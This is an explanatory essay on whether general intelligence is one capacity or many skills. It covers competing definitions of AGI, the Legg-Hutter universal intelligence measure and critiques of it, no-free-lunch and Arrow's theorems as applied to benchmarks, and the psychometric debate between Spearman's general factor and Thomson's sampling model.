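# Is general intelligence one capacity or many skills?

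## What is general intelligence said to be, and what is the objection?

General intelligence is the supposed capacity that lets one mind handle many different kinds of problem, from arithmetic to planning a journey. Psychologists have used the idea for more than a century to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The term has a separate, shorter history in computing. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024) that "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, caught on around 2000 among computer scientists who thought their field had become too narrow. They were reacting to projects such as Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov but could only play chess. AGI is now the declared aim of companies such as OpenAI, and many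 arguments about the dangers of AI start from the possibility of achieving it.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to the research on human testing. A reader who meets the phrase "general intelligence" in an argument about AI therefore can't assume that it means what a psychologist would mean by it, or that AI researchers all mean the same thing by it.

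### Five things the phrase can mean

People often define general intelligence briefly as "the potential to solve many kinds of problems". This definition leaves unclear whether a machine must be able to solve a problem today or could learn to solve it later, whether it may use tools, and how many kinds of problems count as "many". People answer these questions differently, and they use the term in at least five senses.

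1. What makes some people score higher than others across mental tests. For example, a pupil with a large vocabulary will more often than not also be above average at picturing how a shape looks when it turns. Psychologists call this pattern of all-positive correlations the positive manifold, as Kovacs and Conway (2019) explain in *What Is IQ?*, and they summarise it with a single statistical dimension, the general factor or *g*. The *g* from one varied set of tests agrees closely with the *g* from another, according to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, though what produces the pattern is still a mystery.

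2. What humans have and chimpanzees lack. For example, humans have walked on the moon, and no chimpanzee has built so much as a cart.

3. The breadth of tasks a mind does well now. For example, a chatbot that can draft a contract and correct a computer program has more breadth than Deep Blue had. Most AI companies frame their goals in roughly this way, according to *Intelligence*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook from the French centre CeSIA. OpenAI, in its charter, reserves the term AGI for systems that act with a high degree of autonomy and do better than people at most work of economic value.

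4. The potential to learn new tasks. For example, two people sit down to a card game neither has seen before, and an hour later one of them plays it well. The AI researcher François Chollet put this sense at the centre of a 2019 definition, on which intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, given what it started with and how much experience it has had.

5. The power to achieve goals in the world. For example, a prime minister who loses an election can get much less done the next morning, with exactly the same mind. Tobias Baumann, in *Tool use and intelligence*, a written conversation with Lukas Gloor, would keep "intelligence" for innate cognitive ability and call the capacity to achieve goals simply "power". Others build goals into the definition of intelligence itself, as Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did in 2007 with their "ability to achieve goals in a wide range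 of environments".

These senses overlap and often go together in ordinary life, so one phrase can usually cover them all, but they are not the same. Nearly every human has whatever separates humans from chimpanzees, so it need not have anything to do with who comes top of the class. Similarly, nobody could run without legs, but the number of legs almost never decides a footrace because nearly everyone has two. Power depends on surroundings as well as cognitive ability. Gloor suspects that a superintelligent machine in the Stone Age would never achieve anything special, because it might run out of electricity first.

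The difference between breadth and potential causes the most trouble in discussions of AI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI along two axes. The first is whether a machine must already be able to do tasks or only be able to learn them. The second is which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important part of what humans can do. Together these give eight possible definitions, and "important" still has to be defined. A researcher can test potential by timing how fast a system learns a new task, but testing breadth requires a list of tasks, and there is no agreed list. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of AGI levels in 2023 but left open which tasks to use and how many a system must manage to count as general.

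### Skill, potential and equivocation

In this report, a skill is the ability to do one kind of task at a given level, and potential is the ability to acquire new skills, given data, time and other resources.

Suppose Maria speaks four languages. Her friends say she is good at languages, and when her employer needs someone in Tokyo, they recommend her because a person who is good at languages will pick up Japanese quickly. Then it turns out that Maria grew up in a household where the adults spoke four languages, and that she has never managed to learn another since. Her friends were right that she is good at languages in the sense of having skills, but they had no good grounds for saying she had the potential to learn new ones.

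Philosophers call the friends' mistake equivocation, which means using one word in two senses within an argument, so that the premises do not jointly support the conclusion. Texas State University's page *Equivocation* gives an obvious example, in which noisy children are a headache and two aspirin make a headache go away, so two aspirin will make noisy children go away. Equivocation is harder to spot in cases like Maria's, where the two senses are closely related and one is even some evidence for the other. Quick learning is one way to acquire many skills, but there are others, so how much a person's skills reveal about their potential depends on how they acquired them.

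The same worry arises for machines. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Chollet argues that a developer can produce skill with enough training data, so a high benchmark score does not by itself imply a general capacity to reason. Mitchell makes a similar point about giving AI systems exams written for people. A human who passes the bar exam can probably do other things the exam does not cover, but a machine with the same score may not be able to.

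### The objection

Critics of the notion think that people arguing about general intelligence repeat the friends' mistake on a larger scale, establishing a claim in one sense of the term and then using it in another. One example is the argument that people's test scores rise and fall together, so general intelligence is real; that general intelligence took humans to the moon; that machines are getting more of it; and that machines will therefore come to dominate humans as humans dominate chimpanzees. Every step may be true in some sense, but the test scores concern differences between people, the moon landing reflects a difference between species, the evidence of machine progress is usually a longer list of tasks done well, and the conclusion is about power. Nobody has yet shown that these are the same thing, or that one leads to the next. Critics also object that "general intelligence" is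 a singular noun, so people who use it for a large and mixed set of specific skills easily slip into treating the set as one substance, of which a mind has more or less, and then expect the skills to arrive together.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for thinking that AI could destroy humanity equivocates on "intelligence". In their reconstruction, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, which philosophers call the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They hold that the first premise relies on general intelligence, meaning something like the human kind but more of it, while the second relies on instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to whatever ends a system has. If so, the two premises together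 do not support the conclusion. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that the argument can use instrumental intelligence in both premises.

### A live dispute

The two sides often contradict each other flatly. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American. Gopnik argues that different problems call for different cognitive abilities, and that these can conflict. Young children learn fast and flexibly, and for the same reason they are poor long-term planners. According to the Santa Fe Institute's notice for the lecture *Transmission versus truth*, Gopnik extends the idea to the whole lifespan, with childhood for exploring, adulthood for gathering resources, and old age for care and passing on culture. In December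 2025 Gopnik repeated the denial to the economist Tyler Cowen in *My Conversation with Alison Gopnik*, and described general intelligence as a lay idea about how people work, like "life" or "consciousness".

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. On a page of the book's online supplement titled *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, they answer "Yes." Their example is that humans have flown faster than falcons and dived deeper than sperm whales in machines of their own design, although their ancestors' lives involved neither. They concede that humans cannot learn to do everything, that generality is a matter of degree, and that there is no mature formal theory of it. They suggest judging a mind's generality by how much it learns rather than how much it knows.

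The two positions conflict less than they appear to. The "Yes" is about potential and about the gap between humans and other animals, and Gopnik does not deny in these remarks that people can learn a wider range of things than mice can. They do seem to disagree about whether a single capacity is responsible. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement suggests that the same mental machinery serves in many different situations, whereas Gopnik sees several kinds of machinery with trade-offs between them.

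Another exchange, in December 2025, was largely about what "many" means. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only feels general from the inside. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, replied two months later that under real limits on time and memory, humans can solve only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Both sides could be right about the facts, since LeCun is comparing human ability with everything a mind might conceivably do, while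 Hassabis is struck by how far it goes beyond hunting and gathering.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, use the term "general intelligence" to mean the ability to achieve many different goals in many different environments. But they deny that it is a unified capacity, or that anyone can reduce it to a single number without making arbitrary choices.

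### One number, one cause, and what an argument needs

Much of the confusion in this area comes from treating those two denials as the same. One denies that the skills can be summed into one number, and the other denies that they have a common cause.

A common cause is one real property of a mind that makes its scores on many tests high or low together. Similarly, the readings of ten thermometers in a room rise and fall together because each responds to the temperature of the air. The reading *xᵢ* of instrument *i* is *aᵢc* + *eᵢ*, where *c* is the common cause, *aᵢ* is how strongly the instrument responds to it, and *eᵢ* is everything else that affects the reading.

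A composite index combines many measurements into one number, which summarises them but does not cause them. To calculate gross domestic product (GDP), for example, statisticians add up the value of the goods and services that a country produces. A composite index has the form *w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂* + … + *wₙxₙ*, where each *x* is a measurement and each *w* is a weight that somebody has to choose (for GDP, mostly market prices). If a baker buys a better oven and bakes more bread, GDP goes up, but nobody can raise GDP first and get more bread as a result.

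Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, point out a practical difference between a common cause and an index. If general intelligence is a common cause of test scores, a tester can swap one good set of tests for another and still measure the same thing, just as replacing a thermometer doesn't change the temperature. If it is an index calculated from the scores, changing the tests produces a different index, and the choice between the two is pragmatic and rests mainly on what each predicts.

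An index can still be useful. Callen notes in *Gross Domestic Product* that workers and businesses are generally better off when GDP is growing. In *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"*, Magnus Vinding offers GDP as the model for a single measure of intelligence because GDP is so informative. Kovacs and Conway think that IQ is an index and regard it as useful for many practical purposes.

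So a useful number does not show that there is a common cause. Nor does having a common cause guarantee that its effects can be combined into a useful number. Influenza causes fever, coughing and aching limbs, but two doctors might never agree on whether a patient with a high fever and no cough is sicker than one with a mild fever who coughs all night.

The remaining question is whether an argument about AI risk needs either a single number for intelligence or a common cause behind different skills. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* that people who see intelligence as one universal capacity tend to treat superintelligence as the main danger and look for a unified solution, while people who see many separate capacities expect different threats in different domains. But this is a claim about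 which views people tend to hold together, and an argument may not need everything its supporters believe. The safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, quoted by CeSIA, advises people to talk about capabilities rather than "intelligence", partly because some listeners dismiss the risks on the grounds that intelligence is not well defined. That advice works well for a danger that follows from skills a system already has, since a tester can check those one at a time. It is less clear whether it works for a forecast that a system with certain skills will soon have others, because such a forecast needs some reason to think the skills are connected.

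## Can success across many environments be summed into one quantity?

If general intelligence is a quantity, it should be possible to write a formula for it. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measures it as a weighted sum of an agent's success in every environment. The result is a composite index and, like GDP, it depends heavily on where the weights come from.

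### Legg and Hutter's measure

The formula is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in the set *E*.

- *π* is the agent, which means anything that picks its next action on the basis of what has happened so far. It could be a program, or a person pushing buttons.
- *μ* is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and gets a reward for being right.
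- *E* is the set of environments that count. It contains every environment that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Mathematicians call this Kolmogorov complexity.
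- Υ(*π*), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weight is 2^(−*K*), so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1024, and one that takes 11 bits has half that. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight, and Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation of the evidence. They point out that IQ tests already reward people for using it. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in simple environments, so giving those environments more weight rewards it for using the razor.

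Some of the resulting scores are as one would hope. Deep Blue scores very low because it earns rewards only at chess, which is one fairly complex environment among many. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, scores highest. Legg and Hutter are unsure whether humans would score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses.

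Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out *K* for every environment. Legg and Hutter offer Υ as a definition rather than a test, and suggest that testers could approximate it with a large random sample of environments.

### The choice of machine

A program's length depends on its programming language. Legg and Hutter therefore define *K* relative to a reference machine, a particular universal computer that runs the programs. Switching to another machine adds at most a constant number of bits, because a program of fixed length lets the new machine imitate the old one. The choice of machine is therefore unimportant for many purposes, but a difference of 20 bits in *K* makes an environment count about a million times more or less, which can change which of two agents ranks higher.

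Suppose an engineer modifies the reference machine so that the one-digit program "1" sets up a game of chess, and every old program runs as before with an extra "0" in front. Each old program is one bit longer, so its weight falls by half. Chess takes only one bit, so its weight is 1/2. Deep Blue, which wins nearly every game, gets almost 1/2 from chess alone. The table-keeping learner loses at chess, and all the other environments together could give it at most 1/2, but it would score far below that. Deep Blue now ranks as the more intelligent of the two, although the new machine can run everything the old one could.

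In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the reference machine is chosen to suit it. AIXI gets the highest possible score on the reference machine used to define it, but its score can be arbitrarily close to zero on a badly chosen one. The proofs use machines that give nearly all the weight to an environment in which one wrong action leads to "hell", a reward of zero forever. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter had helped propose eight years earlier, is "entirely subjective".

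The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that the ranking of agents can change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple. The theorems do not refute that expectation, but they show that the formula does not fix a ranking until someone specifies which machines are natural, which nobody has managed to do so far. Requiring a machine that is easy to describe on some other machine does not solve the problem, because the choice of the other machine is just as open.

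*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects an earlier step, the appeal to Occam's razor as grounds for the definition. Occam's razor is a rule about which explanation of the world to believe, and a further argument seems necessary to get from that to how much success in each possible world should count.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems describe what would happen if all problems counted equally, which might seem fairer than favoring some. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) sets out two versions. In the first, which David Wolpert proved in 1996, every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples when all possible yes-or-no problems are weighted equally.

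Suppose a learner has seen three mushrooms, each labelled poisonous or safe, and must guess whether a fourth is poisonous. For every possible world in which the fourth is poisonous, there is another that is identical except that the fourth is safe. Any guess is right in one of these worlds and wrong in the other, so no method of guessing does better than a coin toss on average across all possible worlds.

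The other version makes no assumption about how common each problem is. It states that for every learner there is some problem on which it will probably do badly but another learner would do perfectly.

People often cite these theorems as proof that general intelligence is impossible. Goldfeder and colleagues use them this way against definitions of AGI that cover anything computable. They add that a system with finite energy would have almost none for each task if it spread that energy over infinitely many tasks.

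Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems do not apply to their measure, because it does not weight all environments equally. Goldblum and colleagues reply more fully that the real world is very far from an even mix of all possible problems. Almost all possible data are patternless. Of all strings of a given length, no more than about one in 500,000 has a description 20 bits shorter than the string. Goldblum and colleagues showed that trained neural networks can compress real datasets a great deal. They also took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays, rearranged the numbers into images, and fed them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still learned patterns that held for new cases. GPT-3, an early large language model, strongly favoured simple number sequences over complicated ones, and even untrained language models with random settings favoured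 simplicity somewhat.

These results suggest that many real problems share enough structure for one learner to do well on a wide range of them. So the theorems are no obstacle to a broadly capable mind in this world. But knowing that the world is not an even mix of problems does not help anyone choose the weights, because it rules out only one set and leaves infinitely many others.

### A worked example

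Suppose a company tests three AI agents on translation, programming and bookkeeping, and scores each agent from 0 to 1 on each task. It then calculates two overall scores for each agent. The first gives translation a weight of 0.6 and the other two tasks 0.2 each, and the second gives programming the weight of 0.6 instead.

| Agent | Translation | Programming | Bookkeeping | Overall, translation first | Overall, programming first |
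|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Z | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

Agent X beats Y by 0.68 to 0.52 when translation gets the most weight, and loses by 0.40 to 0.68 when programming does. With equal weights, Y wins by 0.60 to 0.53. If the weights are *w₁* for translation, *w₂* for programming and *w₃* for the third environment, X wins exactly when 5*w₁* is greater than 6*w₂* + *w₃*. We can't tell from the test results whether the weights should meet that condition.

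Agent Z is different because it has the best score on every task. One system dominates another when it is at least as good at every task considered and better at some. Z's lead over X is 0.05*w₁* + 0.65*w₂* + 0.2*w₃*, which is positive for any weights that are nonnegative and not all zero. So the company can say that Z is better than X without deciding what matters most, but it can't say by how much, because that depends on the weights.

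Whether one agent dominates another depends on which tasks are considered. Leike and Hutter proved that if the tasks include all computable environments, no agent dominates any other. For any situation in which X and Z would act differently, there is an environment that leads up to that situation, then rewards an agent forever if it does what X does and never rewards it otherwise. X beats Z there, even if X's action would be foolish everywhere else. Dominance is therefore useful only for a limited set of tasks, and anyone who uses it has to justify leaving out environments like this one.

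### Rankings without weights

Another way to avoid choosing weights is to ignore the size of the scores and use only the order in which each test ranks the systems, counting each ranking as one vote. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) tried this with some older language models' results from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. On formal logic, GPT-4 was more accurate than Qwen1.5 and gave shorter answers. Qwen1.5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 and faster. But GPT-3.5 was faster than GPT-4 and gave shorter answers. Each model beats one of the others by two votes to one and loses to the other, so there is no best model. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

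The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this kind of trouble is unavoidable. With at least two voters and three candidates, no rule for combining rankings can do all of the following: handle every possible set of votes, always give a consistent overall ranking, put A above B when every voter does, avoid letting one voter dictate the ranking, and decide between A and B using only how the voters rank those two.

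Averaging the ranks, for example, avoids cycles but breaks the last condition. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on world history by accuracy, speed and answer length, and Claude-3-Opus came out ahead of GPT-3.5. When they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all of them but faster than Claude-3-Opus, GPT-3.5 moved ahead, although neither model had changed. Zhang and Hardt had applied Arrow's theorem to benchmarks in 2024, treating the tasks as voters, and, as Gordienko and colleagues report, found a trade-off between a benchmark's diversity and the stability of its rankings.

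Arrow's theorem concerns rules that must work for every possible set of votes, and the rankings from real tests tend to agree more than arbitrary votes do. Across all the combinations Gordienko and colleagues tried, majority voting gave a consistent ranking about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random votes. The figure was 100% when all three votes came from measures of accuracy, and 81% when one came from a measure of accuracy and two from measures of efficiency. So a consistent ranking is easiest to get when the tests measure nearly the same thing, which is also when there is least need to combine them. A weighted sum like Legg and Hutter's never produces a cycle, because it uses the size of each score, but someone has to choose the weights.

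### Is every choice of weights arbitrary?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think success across many environments can be summed into one quantity. They imagine someone who divides all cognitive work into types of task, weights each type, measures a system on all of them and combines the results, perhaps with a penalty for being hopeless at something important. The result might be an intelligence of 3.56. Someone else could divide up the tasks differently and get a very different number with about as much justification. Using human tasks as the standard only obscures this problem, since a test with many echolocation tasks would rank dolphins well above people. Researchers can derive the weights from the pattern of scores, as they do when they fit one index to many benchmarks, but someone still has to choose the benchmarks.

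This argument is strong against a number that is supposed to be right for all purposes, but weaker against a number for a particular purpose. In the example above, a translation agency has a good reason to prefer X, and a software firm has a good reason to prefer Y. The argument also doesn't undermine comparisons that give the same result under every sensible choice of weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept at least one such comparison, since they say chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure.

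They also assume that the abilities being combined are only weakly correlated. They argue that a single number loses a huge amount of information to the extent that this is true. If the abilities were strongly correlated, the number would lose much less, and most choices of weights would give similar rankings.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that neither one bizarre failure nor success at one kind of task, such as an IQ test, shows whether an AI system has general intelligence. For example, researchers can make an image classifier badly misidentify a picture by changing it too slightly for a human to notice. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the classifiers were responding consistently to features of the images that people cannot see, though some critics concluded from such errors that classifiers understand nothing. People also fall for optical illusions, and this does not show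 that they lack general intelligence.

The lesson seems right but is easy to take too far. A single failure can be decisive for someone who needs that skill, and a long run of varied failures is evidence about ability beyond those tasks.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of time, memory and other resources. Majumdar argues that the claim that a system is an AGI has no definite meaning, and so is not even false, unless the person making it specifies all of these.

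Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from qualifying as an AGI. Suppose a system must succeed on 99% of tasks to qualify, and it fails only at tax questions. It qualifies if tax questions make up 1% of the mix, but not if they make up 1.1%. This happens because the standard has a pass mark. The system's average success falls only from 99% to 98.9%, and a small change in the mix can never move an average like this by more than a small amount. The result is a good reason not to treat AGI as a line that a system either has or has not crossed, but it does not show that measures of breadth are fragile.

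### General, universal and adaptable

Majumdar's list also helps to explain why LeCun and Hassabis talked past each other in December 2025. According to The Decoder, LeCun used chess to show how specialised humans are, saying "we suck" at it because the brain lacks the memory to search many lines of play. Hassabis found it amazing that people could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747. He conceded that any finite system must specialise somewhat in the kinds of problem it learns from, as the no-free-lunch theorem suggests, but he was talking about what a general system could learn in principle.

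Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, answered that humans are neither general in Hassabis's sense nor universal in Legg and Hutter's sense of acting intelligently in all computable environments. They asked whether even Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, is any good at chess, since it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better.

Hassabis has in mind a system with unlimited time and memory, and LeCun's side has in mind one with human limits on both. Neither standard is much use for measuring how general a mind is. With unlimited time and memory, an old home computer could run any program that a supercomputer can, so it would count as fully general too. Within real limits, the share of all possible problems that a mind can handle is practically zero for both a mouse and a mathematician.

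Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing the goal of AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", or SAI. A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They say this is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence, except that they refuse to call it general and do not want human performance as the benchmark.

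They expect such systems to be specialists, since a system with limited resources will usually do better at one task if it does not have to cover others. They think a system that had to both predict protein structures and fold laundry would probably not beat a specialist at either job. Goldblum and colleagues describe a trend that seems to go the other way, in which one kind of neural network has taken over many tasks that used to need their own methods. Both could be right if the same kind of network can learn either job but does each one best when it is trained on that job alone.

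The first half of the definition of SAI is a form of dominance, because it requires a system to be capable of beating humans at every human task, so it needs no weights. The proposed measurement does need them. If one system learns French in a day and carpentry in a year, and another does the reverse, someone has to decide how much each skill matters before saying which system adapts faster. Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they have not defined which tasks are useful or important. They say the exact definition makes little difference to their arguments, but it would matter to anyone trying to rank two such systems.

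### Two thousand things

Yudkowsky and Soares address the problem without a formula. *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, begins with someone who is better than their sister at composing classical music but worse at writing novels. There is no obvious way to say which of them is smarter, but if one sibling is better at one thing and the other is better at two thousand, it becomes "a little silly" to insist that they are equally smart.

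The first sibling is still better at one skill, so this is not quite dominance. If the gaps between the siblings are all the same size, that skill would need more than half the total weight for the first sibling to score higher overall. Someone could choose such weights, but would have to explain why.

The weak point in this reply is that the number of skills depends on how they are divided. A critic could divide novel writing into two thousand skills, with separate entries for dialogue, pacing and description. A novelist would then have two thousand skills to someone else's one, without having learned anything new. Counting skills is therefore a way of weighting them, since dividing a skill more finely makes it count for more. The reply works when the two thousand skills are so varied that no reasonable grouping would reduce them to a handful.

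Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about AI does not require summing success into one quantity. They say it is enough that AI systems are improving at an ever-wider range of skills and will eventually surpass humans at some skills of immense practical importance.

Some minds are more general than others, even though every mind fails at something and generality is a matter of degree. Arguing otherwise on those grounds is an example of the continuum fallacy, which means denying a difference between two things because there is no sharp line between them. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, but some people are bald. Similarly, humans are more general than a slip of paper with a stranger's password on it, even though the slip will beat any human at producing that password.

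Chilson and Schwitzgebel do not commit this fallacy. They accept that generality comes in degrees, but they argue that it has many scales, so one system can be ahead of another on some and behind on others. The charge fits Goldfeder and colleagues better when they claim that human intelligence is "not general in any meaningful way", since they argue for this largely by pointing to things humans cannot do.

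The more closely skills are correlated, the more often one system will be ahead of another on all of them, and the less the choice of weights will matter. If ten skills were as unrelated as ten coin tosses, one of two systems would be ahead on all ten in only about one of every 512 comparisons.

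## Why do people's scores on different mental tests rise together?

People's mental skills are far more closely related than the results of ten coin tosses. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman collected the class rankings of boys at a preparatory school and tested how small a difference in pitch they could hear. Boys who ranked high in one subject tended to rank high in the others, and they also tended to hear smaller differences in pitch. In the table below, a correlation of 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means that a boy's place in one doesn't help predict his place in the other.

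| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Telling notes apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Telling notes apart | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Musical talent | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Spearman concluded that all these activities draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". Psychologists have argued ever since about whether it is one function or a group, but they do not dispute the pattern itself. Spearman tested only 123 people, but hundreds of later studies have found the same positive manifold. *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) calls it perhaps the most replicated result in psychology.

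According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a single component, the general factor, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores on a set of tests. General factors from separately built sets of tests correlate above 0.95 with one another, and researchers have reported a similar factor in mice. The general factor also predicts education, job performance and health. These predictions can be useful without being precise. For example, if test scores correlated at 0.3 with job performance, they would account for only 9% of its variation.

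### How to extract a general factor

*On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) describes *g* as the single number that best compresses the results of a set of tests. Spearman used an older method, but his table is small enough to illustrate a modern calculation.

1. Put the tests on the same scale. For each test, subtract the average from every score and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. Each test now has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1, so the six tests have a total variance of 6.
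2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of tests. Each test also has a correlation of 1 with itself, so the full table has 36 entries.
3. Find the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise anyone could increase the variance by doubling every weight. With equal weights, the variance of the sum is the total of all 36 entries divided by 6, or 24.42/6 = 4.07. Giving more weight to classics and less to music raises it to 4.10, and no other weights do better. This sum is the first principal component.
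4. Divide its variance by the total. 4.10/6 is about 0.68, so the component carries 68% of the variance.
5. Correlate each test with the component. These correlations, which psychologists call loadings, run from 0.94 for classics down to 0.72 for music.

The same steps work for any complete table of scores, including AI models' scores on benchmarks. Psychologists often instead use factor analysis, which differs mainly in setting aside the variation unique to each test.

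As Kovacs and Conway stress, a table in which every correlation is positive always yields a general factor on which every test loads positively. Because this is mathematically guaranteed, finding the factor adds nothing to the discovery of the positive manifold and cannot explain it. The size of the factor does depend on the data. If *n* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the first component accounts for (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* of the variance, which is 14.5% for ten tests that correlate at only 0.05.

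A single factor, *g*, also leaves much of the pattern in test scores unexplained. Vocabulary correlates more strongly with reading comprehension than with the ability to picture a rotating shape. In 1938 the psychologist Louis Thurstone tried to replace *g* with several independent abilities, but those abilities also correlated with one another. Most psychologists now use a hierarchy, with tests at the bottom, broad abilities such as verbal and spatial ability above them, and *g* at the top. The broad ability closest to *g* is fluid reasoning, the ability to solve new problems without relying on prior learning. Studies have found that it correlates with *g* at 0.93 or higher.

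### One common cause

The simplest explanation is that some property of a person's mind or brain affects every score, as the temperature of a room affects every thermometer in it. If tests share only this cause, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings (each test's correlation with the cause). Classics should then correlate more strongly than French with every other test, and always in the same ratio. In the table, the ratio is 1.16 for English, 1.04 for mathematics, 1.02 for telling notes apart and 1.11 for music. These ratios are close, and Spearman thought the whole table was far too regular to be a coincidence.

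It is much less clear what the cause could be. Spearman later proposed a kind of mental energy, and Arthur Jensen, the best-known defender of *g* in the late twentieth century, favoured the speed of mental operations. Other candidates include brain size and the efficiency of nerve cells. Many of these are related to test scores, but none is generally accepted as the cause of *g*. Kovacs and Conway regard the condition of the brain's white matter, the wiring between its regions, as a promising candidate, but it accounts for only about 10% of the differences in *g*.

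### Overlapping samples of many small elements

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916) that Spearman's regular pattern can appear without any cause common to all the tests. Each of his ten "tests" was scored by adding up a set of dice. Some dice counted toward several tests, but none toward more than five. Thomson and some students threw 145 dice 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class. The results passed Spearman's own check for a general factor, although Thomson had built the tests without one.

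Thomson had carefully chosen which dice to share, and Spearman objected to the arrangement. But Thomson later argued that chance alone could make scores rise together. Suppose the mind contains 100 small, independent elements, so that strength in one doesn't predict strength in another. Each test draws on 60 of them at random, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in those 60.

- A second test draws on 60% of all the elements, so on average it includes 60% of the 60 in the first test. The two tests share 36.
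- If all elements vary equally, the correlation between the tests is the share of elements they have in common, 36/60 = 0.6. (If one test used *m* elements and the other *n*, it would be the number shared divided by √(*mn*).)
- With ten such tests, the first component carries (1 + 9 × 0.6)/10 = 64% of the variance.

This is slightly more of the variance than the component usually accounts for in real test results, even though the model includes no general ability. On average, all ten tests share fewer than one of the 100 elements. If each test drew on 44 elements instead of 60, the component would account for about 50% of the variance.

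This mind would be hard to distinguish from one with a common cause using only the correlations between tests. Each person has a total strength across the 100 elements, and each test correlates with that total at about 0.77. Multiplying two of these correlations gives about 0.6, which is the correlation we would expect between two tests if the total were their common cause. Kovacs and Conway report that Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn showed in 2009 that Thomson's model cannot be statistically distinguished from Spearman's.

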